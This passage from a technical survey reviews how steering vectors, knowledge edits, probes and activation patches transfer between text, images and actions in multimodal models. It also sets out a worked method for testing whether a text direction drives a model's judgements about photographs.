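Zeng and colleagues also made vectors in UniAR for properties that seem to belong to only one modality. They made the formality vector from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". It worked as expected in text, where steering towards formality reduced contractions in messages to a friend from 49 to none over 20 prompts.

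With the same vector added to image tokens, people appeared in suits, shoes became dress shoes and a basket of laundry became neatly stacked. None of the prompts mentioned clothing style or formality. Steering in the opposite direction made the scenes warmer and more cluttered, and at high strengths they began to look like illustrations.

In generated images, a vector from English sentences to their French translations gave houses mansard roofs, turned a parked car into a vintage one and filled posters with invented words that looked French. It also made people look more feminine. The effect depended on what the prompt left unspecified, since scenes explicitly set in East Asia stayed there at every steering strength. A vector from English to Chinese changed the language of generated text, but in images it mostly added lettering.

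For a visual property, they compared ordinary images with versions reduced to 48 by 48 pixels. Steering text towards low resolution shortened a typical answer from 65 words to 36 and made it vaguer. When asked to describe a day in the city that included a view from a window, the model wrote of a "blurry view of the city" and added "I'm not sure what I'm doing". Other vectors of the same magnitude, including random ones, left the answers at 57 to 73 words, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the shortening.

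These effects could come from shared concepts or from associations in the training data. A formal email and a suit can both be examples of formality. But French grammar and a mansard roof have no meaning in common, and are most likely linked because French text often accompanies pictures of France. The difference between English and French sentences would then include whatever else the model associates with French. The scenes set in East Asia fit the association explanation, because an association can fill in what a prompt leaves unspecified, but an explicit instruction overrides it.

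The resolution vector may also work by association. People who describe a blurred photograph tend to write less and to express uncertainty, and UniAR learned from many examples of text about images. Steering could therefore make it write as if it had received a blurred image, even if it has no general concept of vagueness that applies to both pictures and prose. UniAR mentioned pixelated objects in answers to a prompt that stated there was no image, which supports this explanation.

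Steering cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that one vector will affect both modalities. A better test would separate a concept from the things that usually appear with it. For example, researchers could train a model on data in which formal captions accompany casually dressed people as often as people in suits. If the formality vector still produced suits, co-occurrence in that data could not be the reason. The distinction is less clear for emotion, because a smile is part of what "happy" means in a picture.

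These examples are all qualitative, and the vectors did not always transfer. A vector for camera height changed images cleanly but had almost no effect on freely written text. It shifted the probabilities of the next word without changing which word was most likely.

### Models with separate weights for images

Yu Wang and Sharon Li's *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* (2026) had found a stronger asymmetry. According to Zeng and colleagues, text vectors transferred well to image generation, but image vectors had much less effect on text, including in models that generate text and image tokens in sequence.

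Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, a unified model for understanding and generating images introduced in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). According to *G$^2$TR* (2026), BAGEL has separate experts (sets of weights) and visual encoders for understanding and generation. The two experts interact through self-attention over the same sequence of tokens. BAGEL also generates images by diffusion rather than token by token. A direction that its image-generating weights use may therefore have little meaning in the weights that produce text.

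The separate weights are a plausible cause of the asymmetry, but the two studies also differed in method. Wang and Li derived their image vectors from minimal pairs of text inputs, whereas Zeng and colleagues used pairs of edited images. Wang and Li also measured the effect on text using short answers to questions, where a concept has fewer chances to appear than in a free description.

The results also differ less than their headlines suggest. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, average recovery was 1.04 on images and 0.68 on text, and image vectors did poorly on text in the early and middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid. Only UniAR showed strong transfer in both directions throughout. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because its image tokens come from an encoder trained to match images with language.

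Kang and colleagues (2026) found that transfer also depended on architecture when they trained models instead of steering them. In models with a fully shared transformer and a single visual encoder, training a skill in image understanding also improved the same skill in image generation, and vice versa. More loosely coupled models showed little or no such transfer. UniAR is a fully shared model of this kind and BAGEL is more loosely coupled, but no one has yet compared steering in models that differ only in how many of their weights are shared across tasks.

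## Facts edited in text and tested in generated images

The steering experiments changed general properties, such as how happy or how blue a picture looked. Changing a single fact is harder. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called UniKE to test whether a model altered to write a new fact, such as that apples are blue, also draws pictures that match it. It usually does not. These results are the strongest evidence that a model generating both text and images can give a fact in text without using it in pictures.

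### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a model by altering a few of its weights instead of retraining it. To change the apple's colour, a researcher starts with an incomplete statement, "The colour of the apple is", and a target, "blue". The editing method finds a change $r$ to the middle-layer activations that would make the model continue with "blue". It then alters the feed-forward weights so that they produce this change when the model processes the statement.

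Let $k$ be the input that a weight matrix $W$ receives at the word "apple" in that statement. For a single edit, and leaving out the terms that protect other facts, the smallest sufficient change is

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,k^\top}{k\cdot k}$$

For the original statement, the output is now $W'k = Wk + r$, as intended. For any other input $q$, the output changes by $\frac{k\cdot q}{k\cdot k}\,r$. If a request for a picture of an apple produces an input with the same length as $k$ and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it, only 30% of the edit takes effect. Some limit like this is necessary, because a new fact about apples should not change what the model writes about bananas. But the limit also means the edit may have little effect in contexts unlike the original statement.

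Gao and colleagues used three editing methods of this type, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit confines the change to directions that the model's other inputs hardly use. The researchers had to relax this restriction in two of their three models. Their explanation is that the edited layers also handle images and so have fewer unused directions. The researchers applied the edits one after another to the same model, so later edits could disturb earlier ones.

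### Text success and image success

UniKE covers 2,971 edited subjects. Of these, 964 receive a new attribute (colour, material, shape, size or pattern), and 2,007 receive a new relation, such as a different occupation or location. Each attribute edit has up to four image prompts of increasing difficulty, which describe the object alone, in a realistic setting, among other objects, and as a derived product, such as sauce made from a tomato. This gives 5,535 test instances in total.

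No prompt reveals the old or the new answer. If the edit gives peacocks plumage with a floral pattern, for example, the first prompt describes only a plain studio shot of a peacock. A large vision-language model then checks whether the picture shows the new fact.

The three models were Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2. In each, a language model reads the prompt and passes activations to a separate diffusion transformer, which draws the image. Gao and colleagues edited only the language model. The overall results with PMET were:

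| | Ovis-U1 | BLIP3o-4B | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in text | 72.2% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Correct in images | 9.7% | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Correct in images after describing the subject first | 28.3% | 19.3% | 16.0% |

The 18.5% for BLIP3o-4B was the highest overall image score for any model and method without a description. The highest text score was 91.9%, for relation edits in OmniGen2 with AlphaEdit, but only 13.2% of the images showed the new relations. The scores for attribute edits appear to leave out the harder stages, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 959, the number of prompts in the easiest stage.

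The text test is lenient. A model passes if its most likely next token matches the first token of the target, so for "polka dots" it may need to produce only part of "polka". The test also uses the exact statement that the researchers edited. When they placed the same object in a realistic context, as in "the peacock in its natural habitat", text success on attributes fell by roughly 70%, which implies a drop from just under half of the edits to about 14%. That is close to the 6% to 13% of images that showed the new attribute.

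Much of the apparent gap between text and images may therefore be a gap between the original statement and any other context. The comparison is rough because a model can also fail the reworded test by starting a correct answer with a different token. It also covers only attributes, since each relation edit had only one wording.

### The signal on its way to the image generator

To find where the edits lose their effect, Gao and colleagues gave the models the same neutral image prompts before and after editing. They measured how much the activations changed in 100 cases edited with PMET:

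| | Ovis-U1 | BLIP3o-4B | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the image generator receives | All text tokens, through a projection | 64 learned query tokens | All text tokens |
| Change leaving the language model, relative to the whole signal | 0.078 | 0.527 | 0.262 |
| Cosine distance from the unedited model at the generator's input | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| The same distance after describing the subject first | 0.154 | 0.064 | 0.092 |

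Gao and colleagues suspect that a fixed projection in Ovis-U1 is a bottleneck. It reduces each token from 4,096 numbers to 1,536 and discards any part of the edit that lies in the other 2,560 directions. A change in a random direction would on average keep 37.5% of its squared length (1,536/4,096). The PMET edits kept 34.8%, so they do not line up with the directions that the projection preserves. Inside the image generator, the change then stayed almost the same size from layer to layer.

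However, the projection also discards part of the ordinary signal, so it weakens the edit only if it removes a larger share of the edit than of that signal. It does not seem to do so, since the edit's relative size was 0.078 before the projection and 0.077 in a separate measurement at the generator's input. The change was already small when it left the language model, and the projection cannot have caused that. A likelier reason is that image prompts trigger the edit only weakly, as in the formula above.

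A large change in the signal is not enough either. In BLIP3o-4B, the change was about half the size of the whole signal, but more than four in five images were still wrong. The change may point in a direction that the image generator does not render as blue, or it may include side effects of many earlier edits. Gao and colleagues suggest that the edits are poorly aligned with what the generator uses, but they mainly measured the size of the change. Comparing its direction with that of the change caused by writing "blue apple" in the prompt would test their suggestion more directly.

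### Describing the subject before drawing it

Gao and colleagues also had each edited model write out the information it had about the subject and describe how the subject should look, then added this description to the image prompt. Image success rose for every combination of model and editing method, by 18.6 points in Ovis-U1 with PMET but only 0.8 points in BLIP3o-4B with the same method. BLIP3o-4B compresses all its text into 64 vectors, which may limit how much a description can add. The descriptions also moved the generator's input further from that of the unedited model. Any added paragraph would probably do this, and the researchers did not test an unrelated one.

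This remedy works around the missing connection. Once the description contains the word "blue", the image generator receives an ordinary request for a blue apple and no longer depends on the edited fact. The remedy still often fails. With PMET, Ovis-U1's descriptions named the new answer for 53.6% of edits, but only 28.3% of its images showed it. Some of the facts, such as who created something, are hard to draw or to recognise in a picture.

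Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, found that reasoning in text before drawing also helps with arithmetic. When they asked BAGEL to draw, for example, as many erasers as 3 − 2, it succeeded on 7% of the easiest problems without reasoning and 60% with it. They then fine-tuned it on images it had drawn correctly after reasoning, but left the reasoning out of the training data. Its success rate without reasoning rose to 29%, so training can partly connect what the model can work out in text to what it draws.

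### Other explanations for the low scores

Gao and colleagues give no image scores for unedited models, so it is unclear how often a model would pass UniKE's test by chance, or how often it can draw facts it already knows. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a rough answer to the second question in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*. They tested unedited models on each fact in both text and images, for example by asking for a photo of the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*.

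On these questions about world knowledge, OmniGen2 was correct 86.2% of the time in text and 35.5% in images. Ovis-U1 scored 87.3% and 43.1%. The two models therefore produced 41% and 49% as many correct images as correct text answers. For facts edited with PMET, these ratios are only 15% and 13%. The questions are different, but the ordinary difficulty of depicting facts in images seems to explain only part of UniKE's gap.

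Visual habits could explain more of the failures, because a model trained on many pictures of red apples has to override them to draw a blue one. Niu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing ten characters, including Kaelorix, whose favourite fruit is the strawberry. They fine-tuned the language side of four models on text about each character, and tested images only after a model had answered every text question correctly. The models still drew the right person, fruit or flower in only 4% to 16% of cases. So an edit can fail to carry over to images even when there is no old habit to override and the text test is strict. When BAGEL reasoned before drawing, its score rose from 6% to 44%. The scores are consistent with about 50 test images per model, so small differences between models mean little.

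Facts learned through image generation can also fail to transfer to text. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, taught three models new facts, such as the number on a fictional person's jersey, only through images that the models learned to generate. SenseNova-U1, which generates pixels without a separate pretrained image encoder, drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never gave it in text. Across seven kinds of fact, the three models' average text accuracy was between 8.9% and 20.0%, compared with 16.0% for random guessing.

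A model can answer more accurately after drawing a picture, just as writing first can help it draw. Li and colleagues trained GLM-Omni, another of the three models, to combine drawing and answering for half of the fictional subjects. On the other half, its accuracy was 26.9% when it answered directly and 41.1% when it drew a picture first.

### Why steering can succeed where editing fails

Zeng and colleagues cite the UniKE result as evidence of separation between text and images, in contrast to their own finding that steering vectors transfer. But in UniKE's models, the edited layers only prepare the input for a separate image generator with its own weights. Zeng and colleagues steered models that generate text and image tokens with the same layers, and they added the vectors directly to the image tokens.

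Facts can still fail to transfer when more of the model is shared. GLM-Omni is trained to predict text and image tokens with a single objective, but before the extra training, its text accuracy on facts learned from images was no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues found little transfer in Show-o, which uses one transformer both to generate images and to answer questions about them. When they fine-tuned it on image generation with deliberately wrong object names, such as "rice cooker" for a microwave oven, its answers about images barely changed.

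The kind of intervention probably matters as well. Steering acts on every generated token whatever the prompt, whereas the effect of a weight edit depends on how closely the current context resembles the original statement. The model has to retrieve the edited fact, and a prompt for a studio photograph of an apple doesn't mention colour. This would also explain why a written description helps, since it makes the model retrieve the fact before generating the image.

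The tests for steering were also easier to pass. A vector for blue passes if the steered picture looks bluer than the unsteered one, even if the background has changed more than the apple. In UniKE, the apple itself has to be blue, so the edit has to link the colour to that object.

The two results are compatible because a model may have a direction for "blue" that affects both text and images without having a common mechanism that recalls "apples are blue" for both. The Atlantis cities showed a similar pattern within text, since fine-tuning could leave new facts outside a map that all the tasks used. Testing both weight edits and steering vectors on UniAR, the model in which steering transferred best, would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the kind of intervention.

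## What latent edits can reveal about cross-modal behaviour

Suppose an investigator finds a direction for "hot" in a model's text activations and wants to know how the model judges whether objects in kitchen photographs are safe to touch. The investigator could use the direction to detect whether the model represents a pictured pan as hot. They could also edit the activations along that direction, to test whether the model's judgements depend on it or to control what the model says.

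These three uses need different evidence. A detector works if photographs of hot things move the activations along the direction, even if no later layer responds to it. For control, a vector is useful if it produces the right output, even by a route the model doesn't normally use. A causal explanation requires both that photographs move the activations along the direction and that later layers respond. Text vectors for depth in UniAR met only the second requirement, since they changed generated images but the activations for images hardly varied in that direction.

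### Detectors carried from one modality to another

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, trained linear probes to tell five emotions apart in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, sound and images. They had 125 examples per modality. Every probe beat the 20% chance level on the modalities it had not been trained on. On text, probes trained on sound reached 55.8% and probes trained on images reached 56.8%. Transfer from text to sound or images was weaker.

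Much of the transfer came from two broad dimensions, how pleasant an emotion is and how intense it is. Removing both reduced sound-to-text transfer accuracy from 55.8% to 17.6%. A probe that seems to recognise fear in another modality may therefore be detecting only that the emotion is unpleasant and intense.

Detectors trained separately for each modality can do much better, but their accuracy doesn't show whether a detector transfers between modalities. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) built detectors for harmful requests that were 88.3% accurate on images and 93.1% on audio. They chose layers where matched items from two modalities were most similar relative to mismatched ones, but they trained the image detector on images paired with questions and the audio detector on text converted to speech. All the harmless image examples came from one dataset and the harmful ones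 from two others, so the image detector may also have learned to tell the datasets apart.

*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) shows why separate detectors are weak evidence for a shared representation. It tested whether classifiers could transfer between photographs of objects and pictures of their written names. In CLIP's image encoder, the ability to recognise photographs emerged first, then written names, and transfer appeared only in the deepest layers. In DINO and masked autoencoders, which learn without captions, transfer stayed near the baseline.

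Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the modality gap can cause it. A linear detector computes a score $w\cdot h - b$ and reports the concept if the score is positive. In the four-point example, the words "dog" and "car" are at (3, 2) and (3, −2). The score $0.5x + y - 1.5$ separates them, giving 2 and −2. But the photographs, at (−3, 2) and (−3, −2), score −1 and −5, so the detector classifies both as cars. Every word has the same $x$, so training on words can't determine how much weight $x$ should have.

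Shifting the photographs' representations so that their average matches the words' corrects both scores. The shift requires no labels, but it assumes that each modality has a similar mix of dogs and cars. Wang and colleagues applied their probes without such a shift, so their figures may understate how much the modalities share.

The best layer for reading a concept may be a poor place to change it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probes transferred to text best at the last of 28 layers. Adding a vector for joy there raised a classifier's estimate of joy in the model's answers by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding it at layer 18 raised the estimate by 0.15, and adding it at four layers together raised it by 0.55. The 26-fold gap the researchers report is between the four-layer edit and the last-layer edit. The effect at layer 18 alone was about seven times that at the last layer.

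An edit at the last layer can only favour certain words directly, because no later layers process it. Across three models, the best layer for steering was between 48% and 74% of the way through, while the best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100%. Steering one of the three, MiniCPM-o-4.5, towards joy at four layers had no detectable effect, so its best steering layer may be little more than noise. The vectors came from all three modalities together, so these results help with choosing a layer but do not test transfer from text.

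### Which tokens to replace

A picture of a blue banana conflicts with what a model has learned about bananas. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied such conflicts in ten vision-language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Even when a model wrongly answered "yellow", a probe could read the altered colour from its activations about as accurately as when the model answered correctly.

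To find where the answer came from, they saved activations from a run with an ordinary yellow banana and inserted them into the run with the blue one. They did this for 100 images in each of nine models, replacing different sets of tokens:

| Tokens replaced | Answers that changed from the pictured colour to the usual one |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0–1% |
| Text tokens | 0–2% |
| Image tokens | 51–84% |
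| All tokens | 60–84% |

Patching the last token left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged. The researchers conclude that last-token patching, a standard method for text models, fails in vision-language models because visual information is spread over many tokens.

The result from patching all tokens is less informative than it seems. If every activation at a layer comes from the yellow-banana run, everything the model computes after that layer to choose its next token is the same as in that run. The answer must then be whatever the model says about a yellow banana, whichever layer is patched. The researchers also point out that no patch changed an answer from yellow to blue, but every inserted activation came from an ordinary image, so there was no blue to insert.

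The partial patches are more informative. In the three largest models, replacing the image tokens had the same effect as replacing all tokens. In Qwen2-VL 7B, however, replacing all tokens changed 82 answers, replacing only the image tokens changed 57, and replacing only the text tokens changed none. If the text tokens had carried no colour information, replacing the image tokens alone should also have changed 82. Some text tokens had probably already received "blue" from the image, which preserved some answers after the image tokens were replaced. The 0% for text tokens therefore does not show that they had no effect on the answers.

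Whether last-token patching fails probably depends on the layer. A model computes its answer from the last token's final activation, so replacing that activation must change the answer, but a patch at an earlier layer may not. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched around the layer where the logit lens first favoured the pictured colour over the usual one. In LLaVA-v1.5 this was layer 12 of 32, where much of the colour information may not yet have reached the last token.

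Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, did change answers by patching the last token. They kept the image fixed, for example a blue strawberry, and varied whether the question asked what colour the strawberry was "here" or what colour a strawberry is "usually". In all five models, most of the effect of last-token patches developed over a range of layers that began 52% to 76% of the way through the model. When they kept the question fixed and varied the image, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had done, the effect again developed in the second half. Last-token patching can therefore work in vision-language models if it is done in late enough layers.

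The two ways of pairing runs answer different questions. Varying the image mainly identifies components that carry the pictured colour, while varying the question identifies those that help choose between the pictured colour and the remembered one. Lietzow and colleagues searched for important attention heads both ways, then disabled the heads that promoted the answer. The results for Qwen2.5-VL 3B were:

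| How the researchers found the heads | Remembered answers that changed | Visual answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the question | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Varying the image | 1.4% | 40.6% |

Across the five models, disabling the heads found by varying the question changed 68% to 96% of remembered answers but at most 7.5% of visual ones. The disabled heads were 1.6% to 3.8% of each model's total. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models answer from the image by default and need a small group of heads to override that default. Judging by the table, part of this asymmetry seems to come from how they found the heads. In the two PaliGemma models, though, even the heads found by varying the image affected remembered answers more than visual ones, which supports their account.

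In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) used a method called LENS to directly compare edits to different tokens. They divided activations into 8,192 clusters and pulled image tokens, text tokens or both towards the centre of a chosen cluster. They scored the output from 0 to 2 on how well and how fluently it expressed that cluster's concept. At layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5, every cluster consisted mostly of image tokens or mostly of text tokens. Pulling image tokens towards image clusters scored 1.31, and pulling them towards text clusters scored almost as high, at 1.24. Pulling text tokens towards image clusters scored 0.92.

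These edits worked across modalities even though the modalities did not share a region of the latent space. But when the researchers edited image tokens, they used a plain grey picture and scored the output by whether it matched a written label. A model that treated the edited image tokens as inserted words could score just as well, so the experiment is good evidence that the edits can control the model's output, but not of how the model interprets real pictures.

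### How an edit can mislead

An edit can change the output because it damages the activations rather than because it conveys a concept. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) disrupted image tokens with noise three times as large as the tokens' normal variation, which probably produces activations that no photograph would. Using a pair of real inputs, such as a blue and a yellow banana, avoids this problem. For steering, an investigator can check that the edited activations stay within the range that ordinary photographs produce. A text vector for an unrelated concept is a stricter control than a random vector because it points in a direction that the model uses.

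For patches, Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, used activations from unrelated runs as a control, and also reinserted a run's own activations, which should change nothing. (The study's main result is less reliable, since it places the largest effects in LLaVA-1.5's cross-attention layers, which that model does not have.)

Even a small edit can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for photographs of hot pans and −1 for cold ones, but no later component responds to it. The second would make the model answer "hot", but it is zero for every photograph. The investigator patches only the part of the activation along the unit vector $\hat v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$:

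$$h' = h_{\text{cold}} + \big[\hat v\cdot(h_{\text{hot}} - h_{\text{cold}})\big]\,\hat v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The answer changes to "hot", although neither coordinate normally affects how the model answers about photographs. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and has no effect. If a patch along one direction has a stronger effect than patching the whole activation, the one-direction patch may be using a dormant pathway. An investigator steering with a text vector can split it into a part along the image direction for the same concept and a remainder, then add each part separately. If only the remainder changes the answer, the edit does not explain how photographs affect it.

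A third possibility is that the vector only makes a word more likely. The two-colour images used with Chameleon did not fully rule this out. The best check is to ask a question whose answer does not contain that word. Lietzow and colleagues ran a similar check on their attention heads by repeating the search on images with conflicts that mostly did not involve colour, such as a snowplough clearing sand. The new search found 20 of the original 24 heads in LLaVA-NeXT and at least seven-eighths of the original heads in the other four models, so the heads do more than write colour words. Disabling the heads found on the new images changed 38% to 59% of remembered answers and 4% to 14% of visual ones, although each model had only 17 to 33 suitable examples.

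Reporting the best of many edit strengths also inflates the result. If an edit has no effect but each strength has an independent 5% chance of appearing to work, at least one of 15 strengths will appear to work 54% of the time. Kachko and colleagues reported each cluster's best score over 15 strengths. They gave the competing methods a similar advantage, so the inflation affects the comparison less than the scores themselves. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues likewise reported the best of five layers when they steered models towards the pictured colour. The largest gain was 3.8 percentage points, or 11 of 293 images.

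Liu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the edit's strength on 100 examples and measuring its effect on 400 others. Weakening the components they had linked to hallucination reduced false reports of objects by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. They also weakened the same number of randomly chosen components for comparison.

Finally, an edit with no effect does not prove that the model does not use what was edited. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, disabling a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, disabling one head alone was never enough to change the answer. Testing groups as well as single components, and trying several layers and sets of tokens, makes it less likely that an effect will be missed. A comparison with an edit that ought to work also helps, as in the recovery scores for steering vectors. If an image vector also fails on images, the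 problem may be the edit rather than the text direction.

### When the output is an action

A robot-control model outputs movements, so an edit cannot succeed just by making a particular word more likely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Each combines a vision-language model with an action expert, a network that uses camera images and a written instruction to turn noise into a short sequence of movements.

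They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, altered the instructions, and patched activations in the action expert between runs with the original and altered wording. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Replacing the target with an object absent from the scene had much smaller effects. In GR00T, it had almost the same effect as replacing the object's name with a synonym. The models may therefore rely on the camera images to decide which object to handle.

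In GR00T, reversing a direction had one of the largest causal effects but barely changed the CKA between the original and altered activations. Activations with a high CKA can therefore have different effects, so those effects need to be tested with an edit.

Most of these effects are estimates from gradients, similar to those that Nikankin and colleagues used to find circuits. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the estimates with the effects of actual patches in selected layers and found a correlation of 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive in several layers where patching had a strong negative effect. Investigators who use gradient estimates therefore need to check them against actual patches in each new model.

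The researchers measured how closely the predicted movements matched the original demonstration. After "left" is changed to "right", a robot that correctly reaches to the right and one that moves at random will both match the demonstration poorly. The study shows that instructions affect movements, but not that the models follow them correctly. Showing that would require running the robot or a simulation. The researchers also did not test whether a direction found in text works on camera images. One test would be to add the text direction for "left" to the image tokens and see which way the arm moves.

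### A worked inspection

To test whether the model uses its text direction for "hot" when it judges pans, the investigator could collect 200 pairs of photographs, each showing one pan with and without signs of heat such as steam. Half the pairs would be used to choose the layer, tokens and strength of the edit, and the other half for a single final test. The text vector $v$ would be the average difference between the activations for sentences such as "The pan is hot" and "The pan is cold". The investigator would compare it with an image vector made from the first half of the pairs.

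For each photograph, the investigator would ask the model, "Do I need oven gloves to pick this up?" and "Can I safely pick this up with bare hands?" If the edit conveys heat, the first answer should change to "yes" and the second to "no". An edit that only makes "yes" or the word "hot" more likely could not produce both changes.

The inspection would have three parts. To read the concept, the investigator would check whether the hot pan scores higher along $v$ than its cold partner, which would happen in about 50 of 100 pairs by chance. To test whether the direction is sufficient, they would add $v$ to the image tokens of cold pans. To test whether it is necessary, they would remove it from the image tokens of hot pans:

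$$h' = h - \big[(h - m)\cdot\hat v\big]\,\hat v$$

Here $m$ is the average activation for photographs and $\hat v$ is $v$ rescaled to length 1. Subtracting $m$ first means the edit removes this photograph's difference from the average along $\hat v$ and leaves the modality gap unchanged.

The edited cold pans should score no higher along $v$ than real hot pans. If photographs hardly vary along $v$, an edit within this limit may be too weak to have an effect, and a stronger one would provide evidence only about control. The investigator would also repeat the additions with random vectors, a text vector for "heavy", the image vector, and the components of $v$ parallel and perpendicular to the image vector.

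| Result on the 100 test pairs | What the investigator may conclude |
|---|---|
| The detector works, and both adding and removing $v$ change the answers | The model uses the text direction when it judges these photographs |
| The detector works and adding $v$ changes the answers, but removing it does not | Later layers respond to the direction, but the model can judge the photographs without it |
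| The detector works, but only the image vector changes the answers | Photographs carry the text direction, but there is no sign that the answers depend on it at this layer |
| The detector fails, but adding $v$ changes the answers | The direction can control the answers, but it does not explain them |
| Neither $v$ nor the image vector changes the answers | Nothing about the text direction, since the layer, tokens or strength may be wrong |

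The conclusions in the first two rows also require that the random and "heavy" vectors have little effect and that the part of $v$ along the image vector works by itself.

Suppose the hot pan scores higher in 85 of the 100 pairs. Adding $v$ changes both answers correctly for 40 cold pans, compared with three for a random vector and four for "heavy", and the part of $v$ along the image vector accounts for most of the 40. Removing $v$ changes both answers for only ten hot pans. The investigator could then conclude that the text direction contributes to the model's judgements about pans, but that the model usually has other information it can use. A low detector score for a photograph of a pan would therefore not be enough to show that the model lacked information about the heat. Testing whether the same direction matters for a radiator or a feverish child would require new photographs.
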